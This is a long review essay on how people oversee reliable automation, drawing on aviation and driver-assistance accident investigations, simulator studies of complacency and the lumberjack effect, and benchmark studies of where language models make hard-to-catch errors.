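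Norman wrote that the crew was unaware of the developing problem and had no time to find its cause. According to the NTSB, however, the flight engineer had told the captain about the engine and was trying to restart it, and the first officer had warned that the speed was falling. The crew overlooked the autopilot's increasing corrections and then the bank itself, which the main flight instruments showed for most of the last minute before the dive. The captain did not use the rudder, which the autopilot could not control. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot contributing.

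Both explanations seem to fit, but at different moments. Until 10:13:43, the autopilot hid the trend from anyone not watching the wheel. After that, the trend was visible, but the crew missed it. A display of the autopilot's remaining range would have helped with the first problem, but the second also involves how a busy crew divides its attention.

The evidence for Norman's explanation is stronger in the crash of Comair Flight 3272 near Detroit in 1997, which killed all 29 people on board. The turboprop had picked up a thin, rough layer of ice that its pilots may not have been able to see. As the ice disturbed the airflow over the wings, the autopilot worked harder against a growing roll until it disconnected and the aircraft rolled out of control. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the increasing force on the wheel. The crew did have one visible cue,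 the falling airspeed, and the NTSB listed their decision to fly so slowly in icing conditions with the flaps up as a contributing factor.

The automation on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, did not fail silently, although people often cite the crash as an example of silent failure. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with an audible alarm. The crew could see inconsistent speeds and, later, a rapid loss of height. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the crew had no direct display of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines whether an aircraft is stalling. The French investigators, the BEA, found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the data. The warning could then start again when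 the pilots lowered the nose, making the correct action seem wrong.

Better feedback is easier to recommend than to design. Norman admitted that a programmer could write an alarm for a fuel leak or an overworked autopilot, but that nobody knew how to cover whatever different problem came next. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, add that an alarm with a fixed threshold often sounds too early or too late. They prefer a signal that grows as the automation approaches the end of its range. They also found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, which may leave little time to recover.

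### Strong, silent and wrong

Woods and Sarter described cockpit automation as strong, sometimes silent, and difficult to direct when time is short. Strong means it has the authority to move the aircraft on its own. This becomes dangerous when the system has incorrect information, because it will keep taking actions that would be right if the information were true.

Automation failed silently in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. MCAS could push for up to ten seconds, stop, and start again five seconds later. The crew of the first flight, Lion Air 610, could see and feel the nose going down but couldn't see why, and Boeing had not told pilots that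 the software existed.

Pilots had been warned about MCAS before the second crash, Ethiopian Airlines 302, but knowing about the failure did not help the crew because they had no workable way to stop it. They cut electric power to the system, as the new procedure required, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand against the aerodynamic forces. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

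MCAS was a crude system that could not check its own input, so it would be a stretch to blame these crashes on competence. Standard engineering, such as comparing two sensors, could have caught the failure. The crashes show the danger of giving a system authority without feedback. A more capable system is likely to receive more authority, but its owners make that decision.

### Drivers and the conditions their cars can handle

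Car makers specify where a driver-assistance system should work, such as on motorways without crossing traffic. Official investigations suggest that some drivers don't know these conditions and that others know them but still fail to take over.

In 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot system hit a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was not designed for roads with crossing traffic, but the car let the driver use it there. The NTSB found that his pattern of use indicated that he relied on the system too much and did not understand its limitations. It also concluded that the risk of misuse would remain unless such systems could operate only in the conditions they were designed for.

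The driver who died in a 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, had told people close to him that Autopilot had steered towards the same highway divider on earlier trips. He understood this limit of the system, but he didn't react when it steered towards the divider again on the day of the crash. The NTSB thought that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a larger investigation of Autopilot in 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's measures for keeping drivers engaged were too weak given how much the system allowed them to do. In most of these 211 crashes the danger was visible through the windscreen, so the main problem was inattention, although drivers who better understood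 the system's limits might have watched the road more.

Some limits of a driving system would be hard for any driver to learn. In January 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, after fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles. The agency reported that the system was limited in its ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speeds and in darkness. A driver could follow moving traffic for months before encountering a stationary vehicle in those conditions, and the first encounter might be fatal.

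### Accidents without a denominator

An accident report can establish what one crew could see, second by second, but not how often crews miss problems. A problem that the crew catches in time rarely causes an accident, so nearly every report describes errors that somebody missed. To calculate a miss rate, an investigator would also need records of the flights on which someone noticed the wheel turning and no accident followed. The fuel leak is on record only because a captain chose to report it.

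Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Full simulator flights reveal many breakdowns between crews and automation. In service, breakdowns happen occasionally. Most do no harm because pilots are skilled at working around the system, and only a few contribute to accidents. They also cite the common estimate that human performance contributes to 70% or 75% of aviation mishaps, which doesn't count the flights that people saved.

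Hindsight also distorts the accounts. Reviewers who know that the wheel mattered can pick it out from everything else in the cockpit and wonder how anyone missed it. Woods and Sarter say that people typically remark after this kind of accident that all the necessary data was available. This is often true, but the data may still take a lot of work to find and interpret.

These records therefore support the first claim, that automation can remove or weaken cues, better than the second, and they give little support to the third. As Norman noted, accidents became rarer while cockpits became more automated. Other improvements may explain part of that decline, but total harm in aviation fell even though silent failures occurred.

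### The rule on predictable behaviour

Regulators eventually acted on the pilot studies. A 1996 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which Woods and Sarter took part, found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it would behave. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported at the time that the review also criticised the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

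In 2013 the FAA adopted section 25.1302 of its airworthiness standards for large aircraft, which resembles an earlier European rule. It requires equipment behaviour that matters to the crew's work to be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Before the aircraft enters service, the manufacturer must show that the equipment meets these requirements for crews trained to use it. Degani's car would probably not meet such a standard, because lifting a foot from the accelerator had two possible results and nothing on the dashboard distinguished them. An autopilot that silently corrects for ice is a harder case, because its behaviour is predictable to a pilot who knows about the ice, but the pilot may not know the ice is there.

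## Simulator and laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

Researchers who stage failures in a simulator know how many there were to catch, so they can measure the share that people miss. Accident investigators almost never know the total. Simulators also let researchers change one property of the automation while holding the others constant. Two of these properties are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often the automation does its job correctly, and the degree of automation is how much of the job it does. The translation office would raise reliability by buying a program that makes fewer mistakes, and would raise the degree of automation by letting its old program send finished contracts straight to clients, without making it more accurate.

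### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people neglect automation that works steadily. It reports two experiments with 40 people in all. An earlier report on 24 people, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the task in detail.

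Each person did three jobs at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. When the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed the shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

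One group used automation with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block for half of the group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, the automation switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People with constant automation caught about 33% of its failures, while people with changing automation caught about 82%. The difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

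In the 1992 report, people whose automation caught 87.5% of the faults did about as well as those whose automation caught 56.25%, so the experiment does not prove that more reliable automation makes people worse monitors. With only about six people at each level, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Whether reliability changed had a clear effect. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this effect from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who keep meeting something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it.

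The misses in the main experiment seem to come from attention going to the other two jobs rather than from fainter cues. The pointers moved just as visibly for both groups, and when people in the second 1993 experiment had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The researchers had told people in the main experiment to concentrate on the other jobs, and an unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so looking away had little consequence. Still, both groups faced the same number of failures on average, so it is hard to explain the whole difference between them as a sensible division of attention.

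A rough calculation shows how many faults escaped both the automation and the person. A person who missed two-thirds of the faults left by steady automation would let through 1.3 per block if it left two, and 4.7 if it left seven. People with changing automation faced an average of 4.5 faults per block but missed only 18%, so about 0.8 escaped. The more reliable steady system was safer than the less reliable one, but the fewest faults escaped when a person watched the changing system, even though it caught only 72% of faults by itself.

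### Very high reliability

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested reliability levels they considered realistic, since an aircraft system that missed one fault in eight would never enter service. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions.

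In these studies, higher reliability did make people worse at detecting the automation's failures, and they trusted the more reliable automation more. Their monitoring also declined as they gained experience with the system, and it was worse on displays that took more mental effort to read. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, apparently based on the same studies, identifies the difficulty of the monitoring task as one of the most important factors. A more reliable system whose output takes more thought to check would therefore be harder to oversee for both reasons.

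A single failure is realistic, but it gives each person only one chance to notice it. Researchers can then calculate the share of people who noticed, but they learn little about how any one person would do over a hundred failures. The experiments also can't fully separate trust from expectation. Someone who has seen no failures for three sessions has good reason both to trust the automation and to expect nothing to happen, and either could lead them to look less.

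Lee and Seppelt describe a similar case on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the electronic chart began estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The display still showed the ship on course, which gave the crew no reason to look for outside cues. They followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground.

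### The low-prevalence effect

Even in tasks without automation, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images of objects, a rough imitation of luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

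The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but volunteers who had seen many images without a tool gave up sooner. When tools were rarest, volunteers typically ended the search in less time than it took, on average, to find one. An overseer reading translations that are nearly always right could likewise skim each one a little faster.

Some of the effect may come from habitual key presses rather than a failure to see the target. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people caught most of these misses if they could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly. In later experiments with more realistic luggage images, Wolfe's group found that letting people correct an answer didn't remove the effect. Their results pointed mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target, as the signal detection account predicts,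 rather than a reduced ability to recognise one. In simpler detection tasks, people generally move their threshold less than the formula's optimal amount, so they make more false alarms but fewer misses than they would at the optimal threshold.

Although the miss rate rose as tools became rarer, fewer tools got through in total. In 1,000 images, a 7% miss rate at the highest frequency leaves 35 tools undetected, and a 30% miss rate at the lowest leaves three.

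### What happens when the easy errors disappear

People's trust in automation depends on which errors it makes as well as how many. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson gave people an automated aid for a target-detection task. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on trials that people found easy or on trials they found difficult. The second also compared misses with false alarms. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones.

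People who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials rejected too much good advice and so performed worse overall. This was a poor use of the evidence, because an aid can fail on something a person finds easy and still be better than that person on something hard. Easy errors probably had this effect because they are obvious, while on a difficult trial the person may not know who was wrong. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

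If a better version of the aid stopped making easy errors, people would presumably accept more of its advice on difficult trials. Suppose the aid is right on 80% of those trials and an unaided person is right on 60%. Someone who accepts all of its advice does better than they would alone, but misses every error it makes. This becomes a problem when the aid meets a kind of difficult trial on which it is right much less than 80% of the time, because people no longer see the easy errors that used to make them suspicious.

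Madhavan and colleagues compared aids that made different errors. They did not follow people as one aid improved, so they did not test that last step. The order of events could matter because, as Lee and Seppelt note, trust changes gradually and often recovers slowly after poor performance. People who used a program when it performed badly may watch the improved version more closely than newcomers do, at least for a while.

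### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether making drivers watch the road is enough for them to supervise reliable automation safely. The participants were 106 Volvo employees whose work did not involve developing driving automation. On a Swedish test track, each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h with almost no faults. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

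| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief general instructions, no reminders | Car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual, reminders to watch the road | Car did nothing; 5 drivers crashed |
| 3, eyes only | 30 | Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | Car did nothing; 7 drivers crashed |
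| 3, eyes and hands | 30 | The same, plus reminders to hold the wheel | Car did nothing; 9 drivers crashed |

The drivers in the first experiment behaved much as Bainbridge would have expected. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders in the second experiment ended these long glances. In the third, drivers also attended a half-hour class that told them that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer themselves. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the last two experiments (28%) hit the obstacle. All five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

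Attention did not prevent these crashes because drivers who saw the bag still had to judge whether the car would deal with it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same 76 drivers, reports that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act. They reacted later than the other drivers at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to turning the wheel, and some never touched the wheel. Drivers had about three seconds, so one who waited to see whether the car would brake could run out of time to avoid the collision.

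The obstacle was visible, but drivers had no sign that the car had failed to detect it, because until the last moment a car that will steer around a bag behaves the same as one that will hit it. Half an hour of smooth driving, in which the car kept a safe distance from a moving vehicle, also didn't show them whether it could recognise a bag. The class had described the car's limits, but some drivers seem to have trusted what they had just experienced over what they had learned up to two weeks earlier.

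Even a visible mistake did not reliably correct this impression. In the second experiment, the drivers felt the car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they reached the bag. Six of the 16 did not steer it back, and the later crash rate was similar in the third experiment, which had no drift. Either people regained trust within 15 minutes, or they didn't see what drifting had to do with obstacles.

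Looking away still mattered somewhat. In the third experiment, 38% of the crashers glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the preceding half-hour, in which 70% of the crashers had paid little attention to the road ahead. Holding the wheel made no measurable difference.

Drivers who crashed reported much more trust in the car than the others did (6.2 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale), but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been explaining their own inaction. All the drivers knew they were in a study, with a backup driver in the car, and some said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. Above all, the study had no group that drove by hand or supervised a less reliable car. It shows that people can watch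 a nearly faultless system and still fail to correct it, but not how much the system's reliability contributed to that failure.

In related test-track work, no drivers crashed when the car prompted them to take over before the same event. But these drivers had not been asked to supervise the car, so the two groups differed in more than the warning.

Studies of partly automated cars disagree about how the automation affects drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) statistically combined earlier studies of these effects in a meta-analysis, which also covers what else drivers do at the wheel, such as using a phone. None of these measures would identify the drivers in the Swedish experiments who looked straight at the bag and waited for the car to steer.

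### When automation does more of the job

None of the experiments above compared automation that did less of a task with automation that did more. An experiment with pilots varied both how often failures occurred and how much of the task was automated. Pilots diagnosed failures better when failures were frequent (75%) than when they were less frequent (25%), while the level of automation made no significant difference. Other studies have varied only the level of automation.

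In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a hospital system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation is higher if the system covers later stages or has more authority within a stage.

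More automation generally improved routine performance. After a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand again, those who had been using more automation tended to do worse. The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They measured each relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across studies:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average correlation |
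|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by users | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off is plausible because people who no longer choose the actions follow the situation less closely and, over longer periods, lose practice. But the evidence for worse recovery is much weaker than the evidence for better routine work. Of the nine studies, five found worse recovery with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found a weak relationship in the other direction. The average differed significantly from zero in a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. In a two-tailed test, the p-value would have been just above the usual 5% limit.

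Onnasch and colleagues' most specific conclusion was that the danger increases sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. Among studies that crossed this boundary, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six measured recovery, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but two experiments can't establish it.

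The recovery measure shows how well people take over after the automation has stopped working, not how often they miss a wrong answer from a system that is still running. The awareness measure is closer to a miss rate, since it included failures that people overlooked and bad advice that they followed. Five studies found that awareness declined with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

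Short periods of automation may not impair how well people perform a task once they take it back. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes, returned it to manual control for ten, and repeated the sequence four times. People showed no lasting loss of performance when they resumed the task. With only six people for each automated task, the experiment could have detected only a large loss.

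### The dispute over realistic control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the same predictions with expert operators doing realistic work in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Their doubts had grown over many years, and a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists simulator studies going back to 1997, most of them at the Halden reactor project's laboratory in Norway.

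Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from a simple task may not predict what happens in a control room. They recommend studying complex work directly and basing design principles on what researchers observe there.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the lumberjack effect, argue that the study's simulation, measures and results all limit what it can show. Their caution about null results is reasonable, because expert crews are scarce and differ from one another, so a study can easily miss a real effect. But the same caution applies to using an average from nine mostly small laboratory studies to draw conclusions about professional operators. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise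 changed the effect, but they had only three studies of experts.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared levels of automation in a railway signalling simulator. More automation reduced workload in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. However, disruption on the railway is not a failure of the automation. A system that handles late trains well can reduce workload and still leave the signaller poorly prepared when it sets a wrong route.

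Skraaning and Jamieson have since questioned what experimenters mean by automation failure, using airline accidents to show how complicated such failures can be. Onnasch and colleagues measure recovery on the assumption that the automation breaks down completely and a person takes over. In the Bangalore accident, the autopilot worked as designed, but in a mode the crew did not expect. An experiment that switches the automation off would not reproduce that problem.

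## Benchmark studies of where stronger AI models fail

In most simulator experiments, the researchers choose when the automation fails. They can't do this with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they look for its competence boundary by giving it thousands of questions with known answers and studying its mistakes. Overseers can guess where to check if the model mostly fails on questions that people find hard. But if only another program can find the pattern in the mistakes, overseers need to see that program's predictions before the pattern can help them.

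### Thirty-two models from 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. The models came out between 2020 and 2023. Some were raw models, trained only to continue a text, and the others had been trained further to follow instructions.

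Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and the researchers worried that people might therefore trust them with arithmetic. But these models might still fail when a user typed "Add 3913 and 92" and get the sum right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of task and measured how hard each question would seem to people. In the first of two human studies, volunteers estimated how likely people were to answer incorrectly. The researchers used these estimates to place every question on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means people expect half the population to get it wrong.

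| Task | Questions | What makes it harder | Example and its difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | More digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | More letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (50) |
| Geography | 2,341 | Less well-known cities | Largest city within 98 km of Altea (93) |
| Science | about 1,540 | People's own ratings | What light shining through a diamond can do (37) |
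| Transforming text | 730 | Longer texts, more changes | Find the domain in an email address (39) |

Each model answered 15 phrasings of every question, which produced about 4.2 million answers. A program classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and other text that did not answer the question.

On almost every task, models got fewer questions right as the questions became harder for people, but they also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

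Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty concordance by how closely a model's results resembled a step, with every answer right up to some level of difficulty and every answer wrong above it. The instruction-trained models were right more often than the raw models but had lower concordance. However, a model that got 98% of questions right at every level would also have low concordance, because its accuracy would not fall as difficulty rose, even though it would make few errors.

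The instruction-trained models avoided answering far less often than the raw models, and GPT-4 almost never did so. Plausible but wrong answers replaced many of the non-answers. Unlike a cautious person, the models were generally no more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones.

Much of the lost avoidance, though, came from raw models producing text that nobody could read as an answer. These were obvious failures rather than signs of caution. When instruction-trained models avoided a question, they more often explained that they didn't know, which is a better cue, but they did this too rarely to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

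The study also gives some evidence on what removed this cue. Several LLaMA and BLOOM models have both a raw and an instruction-trained version, built on the same original data. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers, so the extra training had a large effect of its own. Developers had usually penalised hedged or uncertain answers during that training. Size mattered too, since larger raw models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. To the extent that training removed the cue, developers could try to restore it.

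In the second human study, participants saw a model's answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They seldom made the dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong answer on easy additions or on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by seeing whether the word uses the given letters. On the other tasks, their checking was dependable at hardly any level of difficulty. They could tell which questions were hard but did not reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong.

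People therefore had a useful cue and did not use it enough. But the published curves compare easy questions with hard ones, not weak models with strong ones, so they don't show that the miss rate rises as models improve. Most participants were also not experts. Someone who doesn't know the cities around Altea can't check the answer without looking it up, whichever model wrote it. Above all, these models answered without calculators, other tools, or the long written reasoning that newer models use.

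### Easy questions for the models of 2026

The best current models still make mistakes on easy questions, although far fewer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

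*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variations. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of answers right on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

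A drop of this kind comes partly from having 16 chances to fail instead of one. If Astra's errors fell at random, with a 2.2% chance on every answer, it would pass 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. This helps overseers, because they could learn to avoid a few kinds of question more easily than they could avoid errors spread evenly over all of them.

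Anyone can partly predict where the models fail by checking whether a question includes an image. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Together, these figures imply that the models were at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had an image. The cue is weak, however, because most answers about images were still right. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with images than with text.

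However, the exam can't show how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because its questions were chosen for making models fail. At least one of five earlier models had to fail an original question within four attempts. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system, so the exam is likely to contain few errors that people could have anticipated.

People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. The exam therefore doesn't show that an office would make fewer mistakes by having people count the mugs. It does support Zhou and colleagues on the narrower point that an easy question still doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The five best models could solve every family of questions at least once within four attempts,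 so one successful trial doesn't guarantee that a model will be right the next time either.

### Errors that change from run to run

Many AI models give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. Overseers can use these differences to spot possible errors without knowing the right answer. Suppose the strong translator reverses the repair clause in 30% of runs and otherwise gets it right. If the office translates every contract twice and compares the copies, a correct second copy will expose 70% of the reversals in the first. If the translator reverses the clause every time, the copies will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

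Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether very capable systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error and runs from 0 to 1.

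Suppose a model answers a four-option question 100 times, choosing the right option 70 times and each wrong option 10 times. In the squared-difference version of the measure, the bias term is (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12 and the variance is 1 − (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.48. The total error is 0.60, and variance makes up 80% of it, so the error-incoherence is 0.8. A model that picked the same wrong option all 100 times would have an error-incoherence of zero, because its answers would not vary.

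The researchers sampled at least 30 answers to each question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and software repair. On all of them, errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take more reasoning. When a model answered the same science question many times, its longer attempts were more erratic than its shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

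The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. If the pattern holds for other models, asking the same question twice will become less useful for catching errors on easy questions, which people are least inclined to check anyway, but will stay useful on hard ones. Averaging several answers has the same limitation, because it reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but does not reduce bias.

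Overseers could use reasoning length as an error cue and check the answers that took unusually long, since a program can easily display how long it worked on a question. This would help only with a model's erratic errors. Also, an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't try again to see whether it would have done something else.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tested newer models, with less clear-cut results. It asked them questions about changes in land seen in satellite images, and ran 226 of the questions three times. The last column below, calculated from its counts, gives the share of each model's wrong answers that came from questions it got wrong all three times.

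| Model | Right every time | Mixed | Wrong every time | Wrong answers from questions missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 62% |

Stronger models gave mixed results on far fewer questions. But the share of errors that a second run could expose, which is what matters to an overseer, did not change steadily with strength. At most 21% of Opus 5.5's wrong answers were on questions it got right in another run. The figure was 42% for the much weaker Haiku 5.5 and 49% for Sonnet 5.5, which was nearly as accurate as Opus. These figures may understate how useful it would be to compare runs, because runs can also disagree when a model is wrong in different ways.

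A single benchmark score can hide differences in how reliably models solve problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had overlapping uncertainty ranges. But Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time. An overseer who compared the models on one run might have thought they could be overseen in the same way.

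Inconsistent results can be easy to notice. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models extract eight facts about each of the 60 questions in a medical exam, such as the chapter it covered and how hard it was. Each model did this three times. Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in the one run it completed but refused the other two, so its overall success rate was 33%. GPT-5.5 completed every run, but only 26% of its entries were fully correct, mainly because it shortened the descriptions of what each question tested. A shortened entry in a finished table is much easier to miss than a refusal.

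The error that was hardest to notice in that study affected a single exam question. The task was to copy the examiner's label for how thoroughly students needed to know the topic, but four models replaced it with one of their own. The new label may have looked reasonable, and a reader could have discovered the change only by comparing the table with the original exam.

### Errors that people would make too

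An overseer might expect a model's errors to be easier to predict if they resemble human errors, as they do on one kind of puzzle. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that involve inferring the best explanation from limited evidence. The share of models that solved a problem rose with the share of people who did, with a correlation of 0.67 after controlling for question length. People averaged 84.6% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right and 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters got wrong.

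This is good evidence of difficulty concordance in models that reason at length, but it compares the models' results with how well people actually did, whereas overseers usually have to go by how hard a question feels. On the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, people scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Some of these problems may have felt easy to the people who got them wrong.

Suppose a contract covers either both the roof and the walls, or the garden, and we then learn that it covers the roof. Many people would conclude that it also covers the walls, but it might cover only the roof and the garden. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people make such logical mistakes because they treat the first statement as a question and are too quick to regard it as answered when the second statement matches one of its options.

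Researchers used this theory to generate 383 problems, gave them to 38 models, and checked whether each wrong answer was the fallacy that the theory predicted. Predicted fallacies made up a larger share of the errors of models that ranked higher in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03), so a model's ranking accounts for only about an eighth of the variation. Higher-ranked models were no more accurate on these problems overall, which suggests that they made a greater number of human-like errors as well as a greater share.

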